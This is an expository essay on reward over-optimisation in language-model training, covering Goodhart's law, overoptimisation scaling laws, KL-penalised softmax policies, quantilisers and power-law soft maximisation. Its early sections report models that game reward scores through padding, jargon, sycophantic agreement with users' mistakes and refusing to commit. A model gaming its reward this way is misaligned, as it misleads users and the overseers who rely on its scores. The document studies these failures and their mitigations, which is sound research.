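# Risk-averse and soft objectives as limits on reward over-optimisation

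## What is reward over-optimisation, and when can changing the objective limit it?

Reward over-optimisation happens when an agent pursues an imperfect measure of success so hard that the measure keeps rising while the outcome it is meant to track stops improving and then gets worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

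Exams are an everyday example of reward over-optimisation. Students who know a subject tend to do well in the exam, so marks are a fair guide to knowledge, and a moderate desire for good marks leads students to study. But when the incentive is strong enough, as Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, some students cheat, and marks go up with no gain in understanding.

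The same problem arises when language models are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In an example from Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was more up to date but also much longer and more hedged, and we can't tell from the comparison which of those properties led to the choice. A reward model trained on many such pairs may learn to score answers higher for length as well as for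 accuracy. A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reports that answers do grow longer during training, through padding and repetition, and that models similarly drift towards agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs.

The agent optimises a proxy reward, U. The designers want the true reward, V, which the agent cannot observe. The proxy error, X, is the difference between them, so U = V + X. This equation holds by definition, so whether optimising U also improves V depends on how X behaves among the options that optimisation favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes the harmless extreme, in which X is the same for every answer, so U gives each answer the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly.

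Distance matters as well. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible answer, and training starts from a reference policy $\pi_0$, typically a language model that has already learnt to imitate good human-written answers. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

If the reference policy gives a particular answer one time in a hundred and the trained policy always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Developers often maximise the expected proxy reward minus τ times this divergence. Liu and colleagues explain that without such a term, the policy may drift far from where it began and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

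### The rise and fall of true reward

Measuring over-optimisation is expensive, because finding the true reward of an answer means paying people to judge it. To avoid this expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, both with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, and with best-of-n sampling, in which the unchanged model writes n answers and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score.

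The proxy score went on climbing, while the gold score climbed, peaked and fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the initial policy's score to zero. The gold score then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

with separate values of α and β for each method. Here α describes the early gain and β the loss that overtakes it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its start about 2.7 times further out. For best-of-n the divergence has a simple formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the researchers could settle on a curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and then test it out to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The prediction held.

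Larger proxies had a smaller β. More preference data also helped, although below roughly 2,000 comparisons the proxies learnt almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty as a remedy did not improve the gold score that the policy reached at a given divergence, and worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also point out that a gold model leaves out a further source of error, the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

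The same shape has since appeared in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic function of the divergence.

More recent cases show several ways a reward score can diverge from the quality it is meant to measure. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the reward for a legal-reasoning model favoured surface features and did not penalise declining to commit. The trained model wrote longer answers with more citations and jargon, and its accuracy on 84 held-out items fell. The whole fall came from responses that no longer gave an answer in the required format, so the model may have kept its legal ability but stopped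 using it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) optimised the system prompt, rather than the weights, against a faulty proxy. True reward generally fell, then rose again after a language model removed the sentences that explicitly described the exploit. Wahi describes a prompt change that raised an automated judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system's precision at finding defects plateaued, but a team watching only the pass rate would have seen a large improvement.

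Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make true reward rise and then fall. Karwowski and colleagues simulated small worlds such as grids and trees, drew random true rewards, and optimised proxies at varying distances from them. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments, though random proxies in toy worlds are weak evidence about the rate for language models. Wahi argues that the outcome also varies for best-of-n and related methods. Depending on where the proxy's errors occur, true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. It therefore seems too strong to call the fall a structural guarantee wherever a policy optimises a compressed version of what people want, as Wang, Tian and colleagues do, or unavoidable with learned reward models, as Lambert does in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

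### Disappointment without decline

Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and it is related to the winner's curse in auctions. In their illustration, which the forum entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are each worth 0 and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

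Now suppose the options differ in value, with V and X independent standard normal variables, and the agent takes the option with the highest U out of 100. U has variance 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The largest of 100 normal draws is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 3.55. V and X contribute equally to U, so the expected true reward is half of that, about 1.77. An agent that could see V directly would get about 2.51 on average.

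| Options searched (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The gap between score and truth widens with every row, and the true reward still goes up. Gao and colleagues derive the general rule. For independent normal V and X with mean zero,

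$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

The fraction is always positive. Even when the error has nine times the variance of V, the highest-scoring of 100 options is worth about 0.79, compared with 0 for a random pick. Since their gold scores did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that simple noise of this kind cannot be the whole explanation.

The table lets true reward grow for ever because it gives the agent a fresh, equally informative score for every option it looks at. Real reward models have learnt from a limited number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, put that limit into a similar model with normally distributed rewards, and prove that the gain over the reference policy is at most

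$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where σ is the spread of true reward, K the permitted divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is short. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, the data carry no information about any of the others, and the best of 2M normal draws grows only with the square root of a logarithm. Once K passes roughly log(pM), a larger budget buys nothing. In their experiments a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score tracked $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2$ = 0.992 for the smallest proxy), though plain log M did nearly as well at 0.990. Either way the returns to data are slow, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ grows by only about 40% over that 500-fold range.

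A bound of this sort explains why true reward plateaus, but not why it falls. Since U = V + X, true reward V falls as the proxy U rises exactly when the error X rises faster than U. If V and X are independent and normal, each extra unit of U brings a fixed amount of extra X on average, always less than one unit, so V never falls. If they are jointly normal and strongly negatively correlated, each extra unit of U brings more than one unit of X on average, so V falls from the start. For V to rise and then fall, the relation between the proxy and the average error must be nonlinear.

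Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of how a proxy and true quality can diverge. Longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns that longer is better, and the policy then writes answers longer than any in the data. As an illustration with invented numbers, let L be length, let the proxy be U = L, and let true quality be V = L − L²/4. The two nearly agree for short answers. True quality peaks at 1 when L = 2, then falls to 0 at L = 4 and −3 at L = 6, while the proxy rises from 2 to 6. True quality falls because the error, L²/4, grows faster than the proxy once L exceeds 2.

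Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) gave these effects their usual names in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Regressional Goodhart is the loss from selecting on noise, and extremal Goodhart is the breakdown of a relation outside the range where it held. Gao and colleagues attribute part of the early shortfall in gold score to regressional effects and the eventual decline, the β term, mostly to extremal ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that heavy-tailed error can also cause a decline, even when the error is independent.

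### When a transform changes the choice

In the best-of-100 example, halving every score removes the disappointment, because the winning score then matches the true reward on average, but the agent still picks the same option. No strictly increasing function f changes the choice, because it preserves the order of the scores. Best-of-n sampling therefore returns the same answer whether it uses the reward, its square root or its logarithm. A hard cap is slightly different because it creates ties among all options above the cap. *InfAlign* (2024) describes a bounded rescaling that spreads the reference policy's answers evenly between 0 and 1 and keeps their order. The result is the same whatever strictly increasing function was applied beforehand, so a training pipeline that includes this step removes the effect of any earlier transform of that kind.

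A transform of the reward therefore changes an agent's choices only when they depend on more than how the rewards rank, and the classic case is choice under uncertainty. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure reward of 5 and a coin toss that pays 0 or 12. An agent with linear utility values the toss at 6 and takes it. An agent with square-root utility values the sure 5 at 2.24 and the toss at half of 3.46, or 1.73, so it takes the 5. The toss's certainty equivalent, the sure reward this agent values exactly as much as the toss, is 1.73 squared, or 3. If the choice is between a sure 5 and a sure 12, both agents take the 12, because the square root preserves the order of the rewards.

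For a language model, the coin toss can stand for disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained reward models. For example, every member might give one answer a 5, while half give another answer a 12 and the rest give it a 0. A single reward model gives each answer only one score, so there is no spread for a concave utility to penalise.

The size of reward differences also matters when the agent must trade reward against KL divergence, because each gain in reward must outweigh the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(U/τ). *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two answers that would beat a good reference answer with probability 0.99 and 0.999. Reward models that learn from comparisons score on a log-odds scale,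 where this gap is large enough that, at τ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the slightly better answer over the other by about 10. If the agent instead maximises the logarithm of the winning probability, an increasing function of the same score, the factor is 1.01. Few readers could tell the answers apart, and the reward model probably cannot do so reliably either, so the smaller factor seems much closer to what the evidence supports.

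Adding several rewards together has a similar effect. In another example from the same paper, one answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while a second does so with probability 0.45 on one property and 0.99 on the other. Their raw scores add up to the same total because the second answer's high score on one property makes up for its low score on the other. The transform gives the balanced answer about 1.8 times the weight of the second, without changing how the answers rank on either property.

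Transforming the reward can also change behaviour when an agent chooses randomly. If the odds of picking each option are proportional to exp(U/τ), then at τ = 1 the agent favours a sure 12 over a sure 5 by about 1,100 to 1, but after a square-root transform by only about 3.4 to 1. Finally, a transform can change how the agent learns. Many training methods scale each update by the size of the reward, so one outlier score of 100 among scores near 1 can dominate a batch, and a cap or a logarithm reduces its influence. The shape of f matters more here than its scale. Multiplying all rewards by a constant is likely to do very little with Adam, a common optimiser that, as Gao and colleagues note, is insensitive to overall scale.

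In the length example, every increasing transform still ranks the longest answer first. If the objective also penalises divergence, a concave transform reduces the value of extra length relative to that penalty, so the policy stops at a shorter answer. That answer isn't necessarily better. True quality peaks at L = 2, and whether the policy stops near there depends on the transform and on τ. The proxy score alone isn't enough to identify the right setting.

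### Risk-averse and soft objectives

Objective transforms of this kind fall into two families, risk-averse and soft. Risk-averse transforms give less weight to uncertain or extreme reward. The agent subtracts a penalty proportional to variance, applies a concave or power-law utility, or stops counting reward above a cap. Soft transforms make better-scoring options more likely without making the top one certain. They usually use a softmax, whose temperature τ sets how much a higher score raises an option's probability. Risk-averse transforms need an estimate of how reliable each score is, or a judgment about which scores are implausibly high, while soft transforms need a starting distribution worth staying near.

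Writers on AI-safety forums discuss both under the heading of mild optimisation. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of alignment ideas, gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimiser paints the car and stops, without going on to fill galaxies with pink cars or improve its score at the twentieth decimal place. The entry lists "soft optimization" as a synonym, using "soft" more broadly than in softmax.

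Arbital also warns that an agent may pursue extreme plans even when its utility levels off. In its example, an AI gets a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Additional pink cars add no utility, but a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still ranks above one with a 0.999 chance, so an agent that maximises expected utility may go to extreme lengths to gain the difference. Satisficing, or accepting any plan above some threshold such as 0.95, permits a modest plan but does not rule out an extreme one. Arbital describes Jessica Taylor's proposed quantilizer as more promising. This agent picks at random from, say, the top 1% of outcomes relative to doing nothing.

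By that standard, risk-averse transforms are only partly mild. An agent with a concave utility maximises a more cautious quantity, but it still searches as hard as it can for whatever scores best on it. A softmax does limit how strongly the agent favours the top score. On its own, though, it treats an average score of 12 the same whether the reward models all agree or differ widely.

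## How does a softmax temperature limit optimisation?

A softmax agent with reference policy $\pi_0$ and proxy reward U picks option y with probability

$$\pi_\tau(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{U(y)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y}\pi_0(y)\,e^{U(y)/\tau},$$

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Raising one option's score by τ multiplies its odds against every other option by e, about 2.7.

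The softmax rule is the best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient τ, which distinguishes it from the many other rules that favour high scores without always taking the highest.

### Why a KL penalty leads to a softmax

The proof is short. Solving the definition above for the score gives

$$U(y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi_\tau(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \tau\log Z.$$

Now take any policy π at all and substitute this expression for U in the penalised objective. The reference policy cancels, which leaves

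$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \tau\log Z - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\tau).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative, and it equals zero only when π and $\pi_\tau$ are the same policy. So the softmax is the only maximiser. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the proof in this form. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the same result from a more general identity and states that it requires Z to be finite. Z is always finite when the number of options is finite or the scores have an upper limit, but otherwise it may not be. For example, if scores under the reference policy follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, Z is finite only when τ is above 1. At or below that temperature, the agent can increase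 the penalised objective without limit, so no best policy exists.

No other policy with the same expected score therefore stays as close to the reference, since such a policy would beat the softmax on the penalised objective. As τ falls, the softmax policies trace out the best available trade-off between proxy reward and divergence, which *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes as the target of many training methods. This trade-off is optimal only for the proxy, because the proof doesn't involve the true reward.

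When the reference policy is uniform over k options, the KL divergence equals log k minus the entropy of π, where entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. The agent then maximises expected reward plus τ times entropy, a standard objective in reinforcement learning. Physicists call the resulting policy the Boltzmann distribution, which is where the word "temperature" comes from. Dymetman lists control theory, reinforcement learning and language-model training among the fields that arrived at this policy separately.

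As τ goes to infinity, every factor exp(U/τ) goes to 1, so the agent follows the reference policy. As τ goes to zero, the highest-scoring option gets all the probability, and tied options split it in their reference proportions. An option that the reference policy never picks has zero probability at every temperature.

### One flawed action among many ordinary ones

Suppose an agent has 1,000 ordinary actions with a score of 0 and one flawed action with a score of 10, and the reference policy picks uniformly. The flawed action's share is then

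$$\frac{e^{10/\tau}}{e^{10/\tau}+1000}.$$

At τ = 1 the numerator is about 22,000, which swamps the 1,000 ordinary actions. At τ = 2 it is only 148.

| Temperature (τ) | Flawed action's share, 1,000 ordinary actions | Flawed action's share, 1,000,000 ordinary actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9998% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| Infinite | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

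The agent shifts from mostly safe to mostly flawed actions over a narrow range of temperatures. The probability of the flawed action reaches one half when its lead divided by τ equals the natural logarithm of the number of ordinary actions. For a lead of 10, this threshold is τ = 1.45 with a thousand ordinary actions and τ = 0.72 with a million, so a thousandfold increase in ordinary actions only halves the threshold.

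The general condition appears in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which concerns language models that settle on a single strategy during reinforcement learning. If the top option has reference probability p and leads every other option by at least Δ, it is sure to take a share of at least 1 − ε once

$$\frac{\Delta}{\tau} \ge \log\frac{(1-p)(1-\varepsilon)}{p\,\varepsilon}.$$

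To get a 99% share in the example, an action needs a lead of about 11.5τ over a thousand ordinary actions, or 18.4τ over a million. The right-hand side is finite for any p above zero, so a large enough lead always produces that share. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue, more optimistically, that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every action keeps some probability. That is literally true, but at τ = 0.5 the thousand ordinary actions in the table have a combined probability of about two in a million, which seems to offer little protection.

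The temperature has the same units as the reward. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the policy, because the constant cancels when we divide by Z, but multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as dividing τ by 10. At τ = 2, a flawed action with a lead of 10 has a 13% chance of being chosen, while one with a lead of 100 is practically certain to be chosen. If a retrained reward model ranks every answer the same as before but its scores have twice the spread, the developer must double τ to keep the same policy. We can therefore tell little about how soft an agent is from a value such as τ = 1 unless we also know the typical gap between scores.

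The reference policy matters just as much. With a uniform reference, the result depends on how one counts actions. If the flawed action has 1,000 slightly different versions, each with a score of 10, they start with half of the reference probability, and the flawed action's total share at τ = 2 rises from 13% to 99.3%. Learning the reference policy from human behaviour makes the count matter less, because near-duplicates divide the probability of the behaviour they represent. But the agent's safety then depends on how safe that behaviour is. If the reference policy already uses the exploit one time in ten, and the exploit scores 10 more than the alternatives, the agent uses it 94% of the time at τ = 2.

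*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* adds a second setting, which raises the reference probabilities to a power α before multiplying them by exp(U/τ). This power is the inverse of the usual sampling temperature, which flattens or sharpens a language model's own probabilities regardless of reward. Sharpening can help a good deal. Suppose the reference policy gives one ordinary answer odds of 1,000 to 1 over a flawed one whose U is 10 higher. At τ = 1 the flawed answer gets 96%, as before, but α = 2 squares the odds to a million to 1 and cuts the flawed share to 2.2%. If 1,000 equally likely ordinary answers share that probability instead, squaring does nothing, because a uniform distribution stays uniform. Sharpening therefore works only where the reference policy makes some answers much more likely than others and the exploit is not among the likely ones.

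The softmax limits good actions equally, because it depends only on the score. An excellent action with a true value of 10 would also have a 13% probability at τ = 2, so the agent would pass it up about seven times out of eight.

### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor's quantiliser limits the agent in a different way, by fixing how much of the reference distribution it may discard. A q-quantiliser ranks the options by score and keeps the best ones until they hold a fraction q of the reference probability. It then picks among those in their reference proportions:

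$$\pi_q(y) = \begin{cases}\pi_0(y)/q & \text{if } y \text{ ranks above the cut-off}\\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ ranks below it,}\end{cases}$$

and any option that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability. At q = 1 this is the reference policy, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser. The reference distribution might weight actions by how likely a person would be to take them, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The agent would then be a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

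In the example with 1,000 ordinary actions, a quantiliser with q = 1% gives the flawed action a probability of just under 10%, which is its reference probability of 1/1,001 divided by 0.01. Ordinary actions get the rest. With a million ordinary actions, the flawed action's share falls to 0.01%. These shares are the same whether the flawed action scores 10 or 10 billion, because a quantiliser uses only the ranking of actions and so needs no units or temperature.

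It also comes with a guarantee about harms that the designers have not thought of. Let c(y) be any harm that is never negative. No option gets more than 1/q times its reference probability, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] = \sum_y \pi_q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \sum_y \frac{\pi_0(y)}{q}\,c(y) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

A quantiliser that samples from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the reference policy, and one that samples from the top 1% causes at most 100 times. If the flawed action does 1,000 units of damage and the others do none, the expected damage is about 1 unit under the reference policy and about 100 under the 1% quantiliser, so no tighter bound is possible. The softmax causes about 957 units of expected damage at τ = 1 and about 129 at τ = 2.

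Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher expected score under the same guarantee. If a policy gave some option more than 1/q times its reference probability, a harm that came from that option alone would break the bound, so an acceptable policy must keep every option at or below that ceiling. The quantiliser gets the highest expected score within this limit by filling the top-ranked options up to the ceiling until the probability runs out. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* explains that varying q gives the whole frontier between expected proxy reward and guaranteed protection from hidden losses.

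The same bound turns into a statement about true reward. Treat the amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward as the harm, and suppose it averages at most k over the reference distribution. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[V] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

*Another view of quantilizers* makes an assumption of this kind, that the proxy is accurate on average over the reference distribution, and finds that the quantiliser gives the best worst-case result. The post also lets the agent do nothing when the guarantee falls below zero. This option matters because a 1% quantiliser can multiply the reference policy's expected harm by a hundred, which is tolerable only if that harm is tiny. If the flawed action in the example has a true value of −990, the reference policy averages about −1 and the 1% quantiliser about −99, which is far better than a maximiser but far worse than doing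 nothing.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee holds only if the hidden part of the reward has an upper limit. Suppose half of the ordinary actions carry a hidden benefit of a million and half a hidden loss of a million. They average zero, so the reference policy looks harmless, but a quantiliser may happen to keep only the losing half. MIRI's announcement mentions a similar weakness when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. Carey finds that if hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, either plain maximisation or plain imitation gives a better guarantee than anything in between.

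Carey also tried quantilisers on three simulated tasks with a misleading proxy. The first proxy rewarded a car for moving right, when the real aim was to finish quickly. The second rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the aim was to travel and stay up. The third task was a pinball game in which the agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers learnt to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. They achieved more true reward than agents trained to maximise the proxy, all of which gamed it. The 1% quantiliser also clearly beat simple imitation of every demonstration in the hopping task, but the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. With five random seeds per setting, I read this as decent evidence that quantilisers are safer than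 maximisers, and weak evidence that they are more useful than imitation.

Best-of-n sampling has nearly the same bound. The agent can only return an option that turns up among its n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the option's reference probability. Best-of-100 therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 100, like the 1% quantiliser, and picks the flawed action 9.5% of the time. The LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers* includes a related suggestion, to sample from a language model that has had no reinforcement learning and choose among the top few answers, and a guess that this would perform too poorly to be practical. Such a bound limits the damage but still allows gold scores to fall, as Gao and colleagues observed under best-of-n.

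### What happens over many steps

The 1/q bound covers a single choice. An agent that quantilises separately at each of T steps can raise the probability of a particular sequence by a factor of 1/q every time, so the bound on harm from whole sequences is

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}.$$

A dangerous machine might start only after ten particular key presses, each of which the reference policy makes one time in ten. The reference policy would then start it once in ten billion attempts. If each of those presses has the top score at its step, an agent that quantilises each press at q = 10% starts the machine every time, but if the agent instead ranks complete ten-press sequences and picks from the top 10%, it starts the machine at most once in a billion attempts.

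Harms that add up across steps are less of a problem. If each step does its own damage and earlier choices don't affect later options, the 1/q bound holds for every step and therefore for the total. The danger comes from actions that are unremarkable individually but harmful in combination. A stricter limit at each step keeps the overall bound but leaves the agent little freedom. To stay within a factor of 100 over 100 steps, q must be about 95.5% at each step, so the agent may discard only the worst 4.5% of its options.

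Choosing a whole course of action at once avoids the compounding. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) analysed an agent that moves between states, some of which display a false reward. Their quantilising agent picks one policy at random, with probability proportional to the number of high-reward states the policy covers, and commits to it. If 1,000 states display a reward of at least 0.9 and 50 of them are corrupt, the agent's long-run true reward averages at least 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. But there are far more complete plans than single actions, and an agent choosing from the top 1% of plans has to generate and score enough of them to find that 1%.

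### Why a softmax has no such bound

A softmax multiplies an action's reference probability by exp(U/τ)/Z, and the quantiliser's guarantee depends on a ceiling for this factor. In the example with a thousand ordinary actions, the factor approaches 1,001 as the flawed action's score rises, and with a million ordinary actions it approaches 1,000,001. At any fixed temperature, the factor can exceed any proposed ceiling if an action is rare enough and its score is high enough.

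The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because KL divergence is an average. Suppose an action has a reference probability of one in a billion and the agent moves 1% of its probability there. The expected harm from that action rises ten-million-fold, but the divergence is only 0.15 nats. The 1% quantiliser can be 4.6 nats from its reference policy without multiplying the expected harm from any action by more than 100. A small KL divergence is therefore poor evidence of safety from rare, severe harms. Carey makes the related point that algorithms maximising a weighted sum of reward and imitation can incur arbitrarily severe losses if the reward is wrong.

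Limiting the range of scores restores a bound on how much the softmax can raise an option's probability. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most B, then Z is at least exp(U/τ) for the lowest score U, so no option's probability can rise by more than a factor of exp(B/τ). With B = 10, the factor is 22,026 at τ = 1 and 148 at τ = 2. It matches the 1% quantiliser's factor of 100 at τ = 10/log 100, or 2.17, where the flawed action in the thousand-action example gets a probability of 9.1%. The two methods then limit optimisation about equally, but only the softmax's limit depends on B, so a single score outside the expected range can undo it.

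### A softmax for values without a fixed scale

In some problems the scale of the scores has no meaning. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design a robot whose objective is a measure of how many goals people can reach. If some unmodelled change in circumstances cut everyone's chance of reaching every goal by the same factor, they argue, the robot's behaviour should not change. An ordinary softmax fails this test. The values in their objective are negative and grow in size as people's power falls, so the cut multiplies all of them by the same number above 1. That widens the gaps between actions and makes an ordinary softmax favour the best one more strongly. Heitzig and Potham use a power law instead. For actions with negative expected values Q(a),

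$$\pi(a) \propto \bigl(-Q(a)\bigr)^{-\beta},$$

where a larger β makes the robot favour the best action more strongly.

Since $(-Q)^{-\beta} = e^{-\beta\log(-Q)}$, this is an ordinary softmax with temperature 1/β, applied to −log(−Q) instead of Q. Heitzig and Potham compute it that way in their neural-network version. Multiplying every Q by a positive constant k doesn't change the probabilities, because every weight is multiplied by $k^{-\beta}$, which cancels when the weights are divided by their sum. With β = 2, values of −1 and −2 have weights of 1 and 1/4, which give probabilities of 80% and 20%. Values of −100 and −200 give the same probabilities. An ordinary softmax at τ = 1 gives 73% and 27% for the first pair, but for the second it puts nearly all the probability on the action with value −100.

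The drawback is that the power law's probabilities depend on where zero is. Subtracting 10 from both values, to get −11 and −12, changes the probabilities to 54% and 46%, whereas those from an ordinary softmax would stay the same. Zero has a natural meaning in Heitzig and Potham's objective, since values approach it only as people's power grows without limit. A typical reward model has no natural zero because it learns from comparisons, so the choice of zero would be arbitrary.

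The power law does not provide this bound either, because its weights grow without limit as a value approaches zero. An action whose value the robot badly overestimates can therefore still get most of the probability. Among 1,000 actions with a value of −1, a flawed one that appears to be worth −0.01 gets 91% of the probability at β = 2. A bound exists only if all values stay at least a fixed distance from zero. If they lie between −M and −m, no probability rises by more than a factor of $(M/m)^\beta$.

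Heitzig and Potham call the resulting behaviour risk-averse in their supplement, but the power law doesn't seem to add risk aversion. Q is averaged over possible outcomes before the logarithm is applied, so two actions with the same average get the same probability however uncertain their results. The risk aversion in their design comes from transforms applied earlier in the calculation.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, write the same rule as a softmax on a logarithmic measure of power. Multiplying power by a common factor then only adds a constant to the logarithm, which leaves the ratios between action probabilities unchanged. They describe the choice of β as a compromise between two dangers. A robot with a low β will sometimes take actions that are harmful by its own measure, while one with a high β will pursue actions that seem beneficial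 only because the measure or the world model is wrong.

The first of those dangers affects every softmax, because each option in the reference distribution keeps some probability, however bad its score. It is worse under a power law, where that probability shrinks more slowly as scores get worse. Given one ordinary action scoring −1 and one catastrophic action scoring −1,000, the power law at β = 2 picks the catastrophe about once in a million choices, and has a 63% chance of picking it at least once over a million choices. An ordinary softmax at τ = 1 would practically never pick it, and a quantiliser would never pick it if it ranked below the cut-off. In their 2025 supplement, Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that keeps opening boxes of switches, a growing share of which would destroy the world. They suggest using a small β when the robot calculates the value of its plans, so that it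 allows for its own future mistakes, and a larger β when it acts, so that it makes fewer of them.

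## How should the temperature be set when the reward model has errors?

Raising the temperature limits the damage from a reward model's errors, but it also makes less use of the model when it is accurate. Researchers have studied this trade-off mainly in response selection, where a language model writes several responses to a prompt and a reward model helps to pick one. This setting is convenient because developers can try many temperatures on the same responses without retraining anything.

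### Best-of-n and soft best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference policy. Soft best-of-n, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses, draws and scores the responses in the same way but returns response i with probability

$$\frac{e^{U_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{U_j/\tau}}.$$

The reference probabilities don't appear in this formula because the sampling has already taken account of them.

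Suppose a model writes four responses, A to D, with proxy scores of 4, 3, 2 and 0. The score equals the true reward for B, C and D, but A is padded and its true reward is only 1.

| Temperature (τ) | Chance of returning A | Mean true reward if A is worth 1 | Mean true reward if A is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (random pick) | 25% | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 47% | 1.69 | 3.11 |
| 1 | 66% | 1.56 | 3.53 |
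| 0.5 | 87% | 1.25 | 3.85 |
| 0 (best-of-4) | 100% | 1.00 | 4.00 |

With the padded A, true reward peaks near τ = 2.2, and best-of-4 does worse than picking at random. If A deserves its score, any softness lowers true reward. The proxy scores are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those scores can set the right temperature for both.

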